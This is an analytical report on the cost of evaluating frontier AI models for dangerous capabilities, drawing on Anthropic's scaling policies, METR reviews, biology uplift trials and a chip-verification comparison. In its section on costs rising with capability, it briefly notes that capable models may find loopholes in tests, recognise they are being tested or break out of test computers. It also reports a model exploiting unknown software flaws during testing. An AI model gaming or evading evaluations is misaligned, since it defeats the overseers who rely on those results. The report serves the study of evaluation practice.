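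A written uplift trial relies less on that opinion because it compares groups of people. In one of two trials with Mythos Preview, PhD biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for people who used an earlier Claude model. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at fewer than 1.8 failures.

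In the other trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. If the 22 people in the two trials each worked the full 16 hours at an assumed $200 an hour, their time cost about $70,000, excluding any payments for graders or comparison groups. Time was a bigger problem than money. Red-teaming and uplift trials take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and relied on automated scores to argue that the released version was no more dangerous.

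Someone must carry out even a flawless protocol, and only a laboratory trial tests whether people can. Such a trial can cost less than a quiz by METR's figures, since the $1.9 million is well below the price of LAB-Bench. But a developer can rerun LAB-Bench on each new model for little more than the price of computing, whereas a laboratory trial gives direct evidence only about the models its participants used. This gap is narrower than it seems because, as METR points out, models beat most of these quizzes within months, and adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff, particularly people who can run the operation, a bigger obstacle than money.

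### Why the cost rises in steps

On a quiz where experts average 22 per cent, models that score 5, 10 and 18 per cent all cost about the same to clear, because the developer just reruns the quiz, perhaps with more attempts as the score nears the expert average. If the next model scores 30 per cent, more attempts won't clear it. The developer now needs experts, and the cost of clearing a model jumps and stays at the new level until the experts' test can no longer clear a model either. Proximity cost, the f in the earlier formula, therefore rises in steps, and each step slopes up slightly because scores closer to the threshold need more attempts for precision.

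Evaluation costs rise in steps, wherever the tests' pass marks are. A field with good tests of intermediate difficulty has many small steps, while one with nothing between a quiz and a laboratory trial has a single very large one. A small gain in ability can make a model far more expensive to clear if it takes the model past a pass mark, while a much larger gain between pass marks can add almost nothing to the cost.

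When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, for example, it dropped the tests that an earlier model had already saturated. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may instead leave out "high-effort" work such as uplift trials, because the results would probably not change its conclusion.

### The zone of ambiguity

When a model passes every quick test, its developer may have no practical way to show what that means. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" in February, when it announced a rewrite of its safety policy. It said its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. The tests were also too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high.

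The zone begins where models pass the quick tests and ends where someone can show that a model is dangerous. Within it, harmless and dangerous models score about the same on those tests. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to narrow the zone but described the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but conceded that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

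Anthropic had a reason to stress the difficulty, since it was explaining why its thresholds had worked less well than it had hoped and why it was changing the commitments attached to them. But METR gave much the same account that month. It said companies could rely on biology quizzes while models did worse than experts, and that quizzes alone were no longer enough once models outperformed experts on most of them.

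### Eight weeks with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to get out of the zone, a trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions, were off.

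The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised with pipettes, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus that can't copy itself, and measured RNA. They received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they did not need, and they could try as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

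The team's preregistered main measure was completing all three core tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. Because so few people succeeded, the result is consistent with the models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

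Results for the separate tasks look a little better for the models.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture comes close and becomes significant if the analysis includes only people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. When the team split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21.

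Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86 per cent chance that the AI models helped at all.

Results on written work were very different from those in the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models were mostly from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Dividing one study's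 figure by the other's would be misleading, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success at the bench. Still, a developer that ran only the written tests would have had far more reason for alarm than one that also ran the laboratory trial.

### Why the trial did not settle the matter

The tasks were too hard for a trial of this size. The team had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concedes in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

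The usual formula for comparing two groups implies that a trial would need about 700 participants to detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with the reliability the team had planned for. At the original average of some $12,400 a person, that would cost almost $9 million, although a larger trial might well cost less per person.

Recruiting more participants would not have removed the doubts about how they used the models. Two-fifths of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to show an adviser, and some hardly used the models. Participants with access had four hours of training in using the models, and a determined attacker might practice much more. However, those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also left out obtaining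 materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA work, and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

It also does not cover attackers who already have laboratory training. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

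The pooled estimate makes a fivefold improvement from mid-2025 models unlikely, but whether a 1.4-fold or a 2.5-fold improvement crosses a danger threshold depends on what counts as "significant help", which nobody had defined in numbers beforehand. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, measured how far the result changed people's minds. They surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, whose median prediction was 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them. After seeing how wrong these predictions were, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

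That seems a small change for $1.9 million and a year of four people's work. METR is more positive, with some reason. Experts had disagreed widely about how well beginners would do without any AI, and now they have a figure, which would make it much easier to interpret a later trial that found models adding 15 percentage points. Parry and colleagues found that success rates of 25 per cent with models and 5 per cent without would have raised the median risk estimate to 0.7 per cent. So the trial was able to change opinion, but a null result based on few successes could not change it much.

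### A finding that rests on a few experts

Anthropic no longer tried to rule out that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training make known weapons, which is the threshold the laboratory trial bears on, and treated the model as past it. It ruled out, with "some uncertainty", a higher threshold, at which a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few leading specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

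Most of the evidence came from people. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. Of three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. In a separate 16-hour exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each team to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably distinguish their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise. This is some evidence against the finding that the model can't replace specialists, but five teams on one defensive task are too few to overturn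 it.

Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence, also in September 2026, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold. But they thought the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, and they objected that no outside body had checked the chemical and biological conclusion before release, as METR had done for the autonomy conclusion.

Arithmetic supports their concern about numbers. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would take the higher threshold seriously if at least a third of the experts, and at least three, gave the model a 4. No expert has yet given any model a 4. But if none of nine experts gives a 4, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 28 per cent of similar experts would, which is just under a third. With three chemists the figure is 63 per cent, and the same rule would have required all three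 to give a 4 before their ratings counted as a warning.

The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one of the automated tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given an RNA design problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field, who had two to three hours each. The model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the list price. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and they asked Anthropic to raise the computing budget or show how the score changes with it. Either would be cheap, unlike recruiting more world-class weapons specialists, of whom there are few.

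### Whether automation could make the upper rungs cheap

The same reviewers wanted developers to build new automated tests quickly, partly because they expected slow expert work to become impractical as models improve. If harder automated tests could replace experts and trials, the steep rise in evaluation costs would be a temporary result of inadequate tests.

A developer could probably replace many of the participants in a written trial with runs of the model, although experts might still have to grade the results. In the protocol trial, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, in five runs with extra tools. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the beginners they were meant to help.

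Replacing the laboratory is harder, because no computer test shows whether a beginner can keep cells free of contamination. As a compromise, METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to interpret the quizzes that developers run on every model in between. If a trial found that models scoring 60 per cent on a virology quiz gave beginners little practical help, 60 per cent could become the new pass mark, making the quiz useful again. METR limits the idea to releases that a company can reverse, which excludes published weights. The pass mark might also go out of date even if the models don't change, because people are still learning to use them, so the same quiz score could mean more uplift a year later.

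The DNA screening test shows the risk of skipping such checks, because its score stopped meaning much once Anthropic doubted that the designs would work in a laboratory. Even a valid automated test stays cheap only while models fail it. A harder test delays the next step, and how long depends on how fast models improve. On part of LAB-Bench, a model came within about four points of the experts in two months. If a new test lasted no longer than that, the developer might clear only one or two releases with it before needing the experts again.

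## What developers did as their models came closer

Anthropic's safety policies and system cards are probably the fullest public record of how a developer tested its models as they approached danger thresholds. The company does not publish its testing costs, so the evidence of effort is indirect.

### What triggered a full assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, let the company keep a model's existing safeguards if it found the model's abilities "sufficiently far" below the next thresholds. A model would reach the AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The two weapons thresholds were the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training and the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. If Anthropic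 could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

Distance therefore determined which safeguards a model needed, but Anthropic tested a model in full if it was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if its scores on automated tests in the risky fields had risen as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise them, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also call for a full assessment. Other models needed no further testing.

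Under these rules, a model far below every threshold would still get a full assessment if it was a fourfold step ahead of its predecessor, while a developer could skip the assessment for a model just below a threshold if it was only a twofold step ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic explained the need for a full assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 by citing the model's strong performance across many evaluations, not its closeness to a threshold.

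Anthropic's assessment had the same four parts however far a model was from a danger threshold. Anthropic had to map the most likely and most serious threats, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats required. It also had to show that realistic attackers could not get useful results from a version without safety training, and forecast how much scores would rise before the next round of testing. It aimed to finish within about a month. Most of this work is easier when a model is far below the threshold.

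A developer's yearly evaluation cost is the number of full assessments multiplied by the cost of each. The claim about distance is only about the cost of each assessment. Under this policy, the number of assessments depended mostly on how fast the models improved. Anthropic published system cards for three successively stronger models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview) in less than five months.

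The policy did take distance into account in two places. For AI research, Anthropic first used an easier test of whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed could not replace a researcher, so the company had to test for the threshold itself only once a model passed. If a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready.

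### Ruling out an automated researcher

The automated tests for the AI-research threshold began to prove inadequate as evidence in November 2025, when Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had only just reached the pass marks. Anthropic supplemented the tests with a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The company also promised to write a Sabotage Risk Report for every clearly stronger frontier model. Because that report met a requirement for models past the threshold, Anthropic would no longer need to decide whether a borderline model had crossed the threshold to comply with its policy.

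Three months later, Opus 4.6 passed most of the remaining marks. The human times below are Anthropic's estimates of how long a skilled person would need to reach each result.

| Task | Mark and human time | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 200× (8 hours), 300× (40 hours) | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold |
| Making a small language model train faster | 4× (4 to 8 hours) | 34× |
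| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 points (4 hours) | 21 points |
| Forecasting time series, hard version | Error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 66% |
| Small research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model missed the marks for the compiler and the hard forecasting task. It solved an average of 21.2 of 45 difficult software problems, just under the mark of 22.5. Anthropic did not base its finding on these failures. They would be strong evidence only if an entry-level researcher could be expected to succeed, and plenty of good researchers might fail to write a compiler in a week.

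The result for low-level code shows how much the margin can depend on elicitation. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a long task. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 fell just short of what a skilled person could do in eight hours. With an experimental one, it did better than a person would in 40 hours. In April, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, with the standard scaffold. It reached 399×, still below Opus 4.6's score with the experimental scaffold. These are the best scores from repeated attempts, so they are noisy (Opus 4.5 had reached 252×, well above Opus 4.6's 190×). Even so, the gap between the two scaffolds is larger than most allowances for missed elicitation would cover.

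Anthropic based its finding mainly on a new survey of 16 technical staff and on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. It asked the staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would probably be enough to let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said no, three said yes, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It therefore gave the final count as none out of 16.

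Some of the five had given inconsistent answers, so it was reasonable to follow up with them. But Anthropic described no similar follow-up with the other eleven, and correcting errors in only one direction biases the result. Before the follow-up, 31 per cent of those surveyed thought the model was at the threshold or within three months of it. Even if all 16 had initially said no, Anthropic could have been 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 17 per cent of similar staff would say yes. Anthropic had not set a pass mark beforehand and had said only that a model past the threshold should draw many positive answers across most of the company.

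The staff's reasons are more informative than the count. They said the model struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity, revise a plan in response to new information, and keep track of a large codebase. Anthropic also looked at how its engineers used the model and found many real research tasks that it failed but that a new researcher would have found straightforward. However, several people thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and was held back by its tools and lack of context. The median estimate was that it raised productivity by 100 per cent.

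Anthropic said that this rule-out was more tenuous than for any previous model, that the margin was unclear, and that models were highly likely to cross the threshold in the near future. If evaluation costs rise as the margin shrinks, this evaluation should have been expensive. Yet if each person spent an hour on the survey, it took two working days of staff time in total. Anthropic accepted less confidence than before instead of spending more to maintain it.

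This does not refute the claim, which is about the cost of ruling out danger at a given level of confidence. A convincing test would probably have meant giving the model a junior researcher's job for several weeks, on many different projects, and comparing it with new employees. That would have cost far more than the survey. But a developer that sets its own standard of evidence can relax it when testing becomes more expensive, so any prediction of developers' spending based on the claim has to allow for this.

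### After the threshold moved

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new policy's threshold for automated AI research is either the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automating research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes this acceleration as two years of normal progress in one. If effective compute normally increases ninefold in a year, the threshold would be an 81-fold increase in a year.

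Replacing an entire research staff is much harder than replacing one junior member, so this threshold is further away. It resembles a higher threshold in the 2025 policy that concerned dramatic acceleration. Anthropic moved the worry behind the old threshold into a separate category, for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and said that several of its past models probably belonged there already. It no longer tries to rule that category out solely on the grounds that a model is incapable.

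The change comes close to a natural experiment, because Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 under both policies. In early February, it found the margin to the old threshold unclear. In a Risk Report dated the same month and required by the new policy, it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research in AI or any other field. The findings are not equivalent, since a model could replace a junior researcher without causing a catastrophe. But the same model became easier to clear once the bar was further away, as the claim about distance predicts.

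However, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen material that Anthropic has not published. It objected to the argument, which does not imply that the risk was high. But the February report cannot serve as an example of how little work a sound rule-out takes at a greater distance from the threshold, because in METR's view a sound one would have needed more support.

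Outside review also took time. METR (2026) published its review of Opus 4.6 on May 8, along with an updated version that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. By then, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview, a significantly more capable model, internally since February 24, the day the new policy took effect. It had also published that model's system card and made its case for the model on April 7, a month before METR's review.

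Anthropic gathered more kinds of evidence to assess Mythos Preview against the new threshold than it had for Opus 4.6 against the old one. If distance were all that mattered, Mythos Preview should have needed less work, unless its gains had offset the extra distance to the new threshold. Anthropic reran the saturated tests for comparison, surveyed 18 staff, collected examples of the model's mistakes in real work, and had METR and Epoch AI test the model before release. In another outside test, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

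The largest addition was an attempt to measure the pace of progress. Anthropic combined results from hundreds of tests and about 300 models into a single capability score, then compared how fast its own best models had improved in recent and earlier periods. If progress had not accelerated, AI could hardly have accelerated it, and this fairly simple measure would have been enough to rule out that the threshold had been reached. But the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the record, and that range includes the doubling named in the policy. Few of the tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made its score especially uncertain.

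Anthropic then had to argue that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries on its own and found the contributions smaller than they had first seemed. Finally, it pointed out that any acceleration the measure shows came from earlier models, so the measure reveals little about what Mythos Preview itself will do.

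Anthropic's estimate of the model's own effect depends heavily on how much progress speeds up when researchers get more done, which is hard to measure. In a survey, staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.5, the same uplift would double the pace of progress and put the model exactly at the threshold.

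The main reason for the finding was less formal. Anthropic's staff used the model every day, and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company admitted that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgment in a way others could check.

| Model | Threshold for AI research | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
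| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Replace an entry-level researcher | Tests only just passed, survey of 18 | Ruling it out is becoming increasingly difficult |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same | Survey of 16, impressions of long tasks | More tenuous than for any previous model |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Replace all researchers, or double the pace of progress | Daily use, with trend analysis, interviews and a survey of 18 as support | Lower than for any previous model |

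The work grew and confidence fell even though the threshold had moved further away. Mythos Preview's abilities may have jumped enough to close much of the new gap, which would fit the claim that cost depends on distance. Or a more capable model may be harder to assess at any distance. Some of the extra work would have come with any model, because Anthropic had to build a measure for a new kind of threshold and the new policy requires fuller discussion of overall risk. The available record isn't enough to separate these causes.

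The surveys don't help to separate them either. One of the 18 people asked about Mythos Preview thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance after three months of work on scaffolding. Those five are 28 per cent of the respondents, compared with 31 per cent for the much weaker Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. A survey that gives nearly the same result for two such different models is a poor measure of how much margin is left. Anthropic did not follow up this time. It suspected that doing so would lower the numbers, and considered the results consistent with the model falling short even of the old threshold.

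### Moving the marks in biology

Anthropic also lowered a pass mark in its virology protocol trial. It had planned to treat an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of growing ability, and changed this to 1.8 only when it assessed Opus 4.6. Two months later, the average with Mythos Preview was 4.3. Under the original mark, the trial could not have supported a rule-out, and the company would have needed harder evidence.

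The lower mark is arguably more realistic, since a protocol with four critical failures is useless. Anthropic said it had consulted experts, and it made the change before it had results for Mythos Preview. But the change also kept an existing test useful for longer, which is a substantial benefit when the alternative is designing and running a harder trial.

The biological threshold also changed. By April, the new policy set it at significant help to a team (for example, one with moderate resources and expert support) that wants to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help because they made such people more productive in general. It had meant something more like constant access to a world-leading expert, and it assessed the model against that standard. The July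 version of the policy adopted this reading and referred to replacing one of a few leading specialists.

Revising the threshold put models further from it on paper, but evaluating them does not seem to have taken less work afterwards. In September, Anthropic still relied on panels of experts to rule out that Mythos 5.1 had reached the revised threshold. A clearer definition may make evaluation more meaningful without reducing the work, because testing whether a model can stand in for one of the world's leading specialists still requires people who know what those specialists can do.

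### One model in different fields

Each new model is both closer to the danger thresholds and more capable, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Comparing several fields for the same model avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had largely exhausted the automated tests in AI research, biology and cyberattack, but only AI research and biology had a threshold to rule out.

| Field | Threshold to rule out | Evidence from people |
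|---|---|---|
| AI research | Replacing an entry-level researcher | Survey of 16 staff |
| Biology | Substantial help to a state weapons programme | Two uplift trials, more than a dozen expert red-teamers, a week of government red-teaming |
| Cyberattack | None | Red-teaming by Anthropic's own staff, a government assessment |

Biology took by far the most human effort. In one uplift trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology, split between a group with the model and a group without it, had up to 20 hours each to design new biological procedures. In the virology trial, ten people with access to Opus 4.6 had 16 hours each. Together that is up to 560 hours, not counting the virology control group, the graders or the red-teamers, compared with perhaps 16 hours for the survey on AI research.

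Both fields had thresholds, and Anthropic described both margins as narrowing or unclear, so distance alone can't explain a difference of this size. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's own AI researchers use its models all day and can report on them at almost no extra cost, while virologists have to be brought in. The long hours did not make the results very precise. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who had used the older Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6), although the newer model did better on the automated biology tasks. Anthropic noted that the earlier group had four days for the work and the later group had three. With about ten people in each group, chance could also account for much of the gap.

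The weapons threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own for Opus 4.6. It said it prioritized biology and monitored its models' use for chemical risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration did the nuclear and radiological testing, and it shares only high-level findings with the company. Spending within a single threshold therefore reflected Anthropic's priorities, and any total based on the company's own tests would leave out the government's work.

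Cyberattack is the most useful comparison because the 2025 policy set no threshold for it, although the policy listed cyber operations as an ability that might need stronger safeguards and promised to keep assessing it. Opus 4.6 solved practically all of Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, when given 30 attempts at each. In biology, Anthropic moved on to trials with people after its models exhausted the existing tests. It reported no uplift trial for cyberattack, which is what one would expect if the most expensive work comes from having to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

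But Anthropic kept spending even without a formal threshold for cyberattack. It said it could no longer use its existing tests to track progress in that area, and it gave priority to building harder ones and improving its monitoring. Anthropic may have had an informal threshold in mind, the point at which a model would become useful for serious attacks, and that would fit the claim that cost depends on distance from thresholds. But if any ability that worries a developer counts as a threshold, the claim becomes very hard to test, because a model will nearly always be near one.

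OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is only a partial parallel. It needed a rule-out for autonomy but not for biology, and METR's work on its autonomy supports the idea that the need for a rule-out drives part of the effort. But the costs of the autonomy and biology work can't be compared, because OpenAI and METR published no figures and the biology work may have been just as extensive.

In testing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave the model's cyber abilities their own section of the system card, with new tests that included one built around Firefox. It then limited access to partners who would use the model for defence, and said its scaling policy had not required this. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

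Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 still did not include cyber risk among its core threats. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this odd, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough. Anthropic had expanded its testing of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, which worried it most, even though it had no formal threshold for them.

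## Costs that rise with capability wherever the threshold lies

Anthropic's work on cyberattack is growing, though its policy set no threshold in that field. This fits the view that evaluation costs rise with capability at least as well as it fits the view that they depend on distance from a threshold. On the capability view, a more capable model costs more to test because it can work for longer, which requires longer tests. It can also find loopholes in a test or recognise that it is being tested, and it may even break out of the computers on which the test runs. A company that moved its danger threshold further away would still have to deal with these problems.

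### Why chips are expensive to check

Computer chips are a well-documented example of a product that gets harder to check as it gets more capable. Before a company manufactures a chip, engineers verify the design by checking that the circuits will do what the specification requires. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, puts verification at roughly half of project time.

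The difficulty comes from the number of states a design can be in. A storage element holds a 0 or a 1, so each extra element doubles the number of possible states. Abraham (2020) points out in *Design Verification*, a lecture for engineering students, that 300 storage elements allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ protons in the universe. A subtle error may appear in only one of those states, for one particular input.

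Engineers can prove that small modules are correct, but Abraham says only simulation scales to a whole chip, and nobody has a good measure of when to stop simulating. He quotes Motorola's criteria from 2001, which included 40 billion random cycles without finding a bug and "a certain date on the calendar". At best, 40 billion cycles are enough to visit every state of a design with 35 storage elements.

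Distance from a limit doesn't help when checking a chip's logic, which in any given state either matches the specification or doesn't. The chip's speed does have a margin, because the company can sell the chip at a slower setting. If testing an AI model were like checking a chip's logic, the cost would rise with every new thing the model could do.

The comparison overstates the problem, though, because even in chip design the cost has grown far more slowly than the number of states. Siemens' *Part 8*, a post on the 2022 edition of the survey, reports that demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2 per cent a year between 2007 and 2022, and demand for design engineers by 2.7 per cent. Over the fifteen years, the first grew about 2.5-fold and the second about 1.5-fold. Engineers keep the cost down by reusing work. Projects that spend very little time on verification generally assemble a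 chip from already verified blocks. A newly trained AI model has no such blocks, since training can change any part of it. The nearest equivalent is a comparative argument, which lets a developer reuse the assessment of an earlier model.

Abilities also come in a rough order, unlike the states of a chip. A model that can't plan a simple experiment will almost certainly fail to plan a complicated one, so a single easy test can rule out many harder abilities. Checking one state of a chip reveals very little about the others. The comparison with chips works better for elicitation, because every tool a model learns to use adds combinations to try. Even then, an evaluator with a wide margin can allow for the combinations it missed, which a chip engineer can't do.

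### Longer work needs longer tests

METR's measurements of autonomous ability show most directly how testing gets more expensive as models improve. Epoch AI explains that METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against the logarithm of human completion times, and the model's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR can locate that point accurately only if it has tasks that the model often fails, and these become longer as models improve. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the organisation must build much longer ones.

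In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, this cut the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the main estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for five of the long tasks, down from six, so the extra precision depends largely on estimated times.

METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the tasks at the edge of their ability get about seven times longer each year. Suppose an evaluator pays three people $100 an hour to do each of 30 tasks. If each task takes eight hours, the bill is $72,000. A year later, each task takes 55 hours, well over a working week, and the bill is about $500,000.

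It is less clear whether a capable model far from every threshold would incur this cost. If the model is strong in an unrelated field, such as accounting, it will fail an easy biology quiz and the developer can stop there. But a model could be strong in the relevant field and still be far from the threshold because the threshold is very high. The next table compares two such cases. In both, the model's time horizon is one-twelfth of the threshold, so the margin is the same on a logarithmic scale. The evaluator uses tasks midway between the model's time horizon and the threshold on that scale, with the same pay and number of people as before.

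| Time horizon | Danger threshold | Length of a midway task | Cost of timing 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 hours | 35 minutes | about $5,200 |
| 40 hours | 480 hours | 139 hours | about $1.25 million |

The second model costs 240 times as much to test at the same margin. An evaluator needs a test that the model fails, and even the easiest test that a strong model fails is expensive. This is probably the best argument for the capability view.

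But the evaluator may not need 30 tasks. With such a wide margin, it could use only five, for about $210,000, or rely on estimated times, for much less. Distance from the threshold lowers the cost in both cases, but the stronger model still costs more to evaluate than the weaker one.

Some of the cost of evaluating a model arises only because someone wants a precise or demanding answer. METR says it does not publish a 99 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model almost always completes, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks for the same model. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. METR also re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had estimated before, partly because some had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend.

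The need for human scoring also depends on the model's distance from the threshold. METR, whose tasks are tidier than most real work, found that AI agents' performance drops substantially when it judges the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Automatic scores therefore tend to overstate a model's performance. A developer with a wide margin can accept this because even the inflated score falls below the threshold, but one with a narrow margin may have to pay people to judge the work before it can clear the model.

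### The price of a run

The computing cost of a test also rises with capability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined Epoch AI's records of token use on three benchmarks, in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair, with the prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

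These trends are compatible because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much computing, the record-setting model becomes ten times more expensive to run. The frontier trend is uncertain because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all models, the average cost of running the software benchmark stayed roughly constant, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. The study uses public prices, which may be well above what a developer pays to run its own model.

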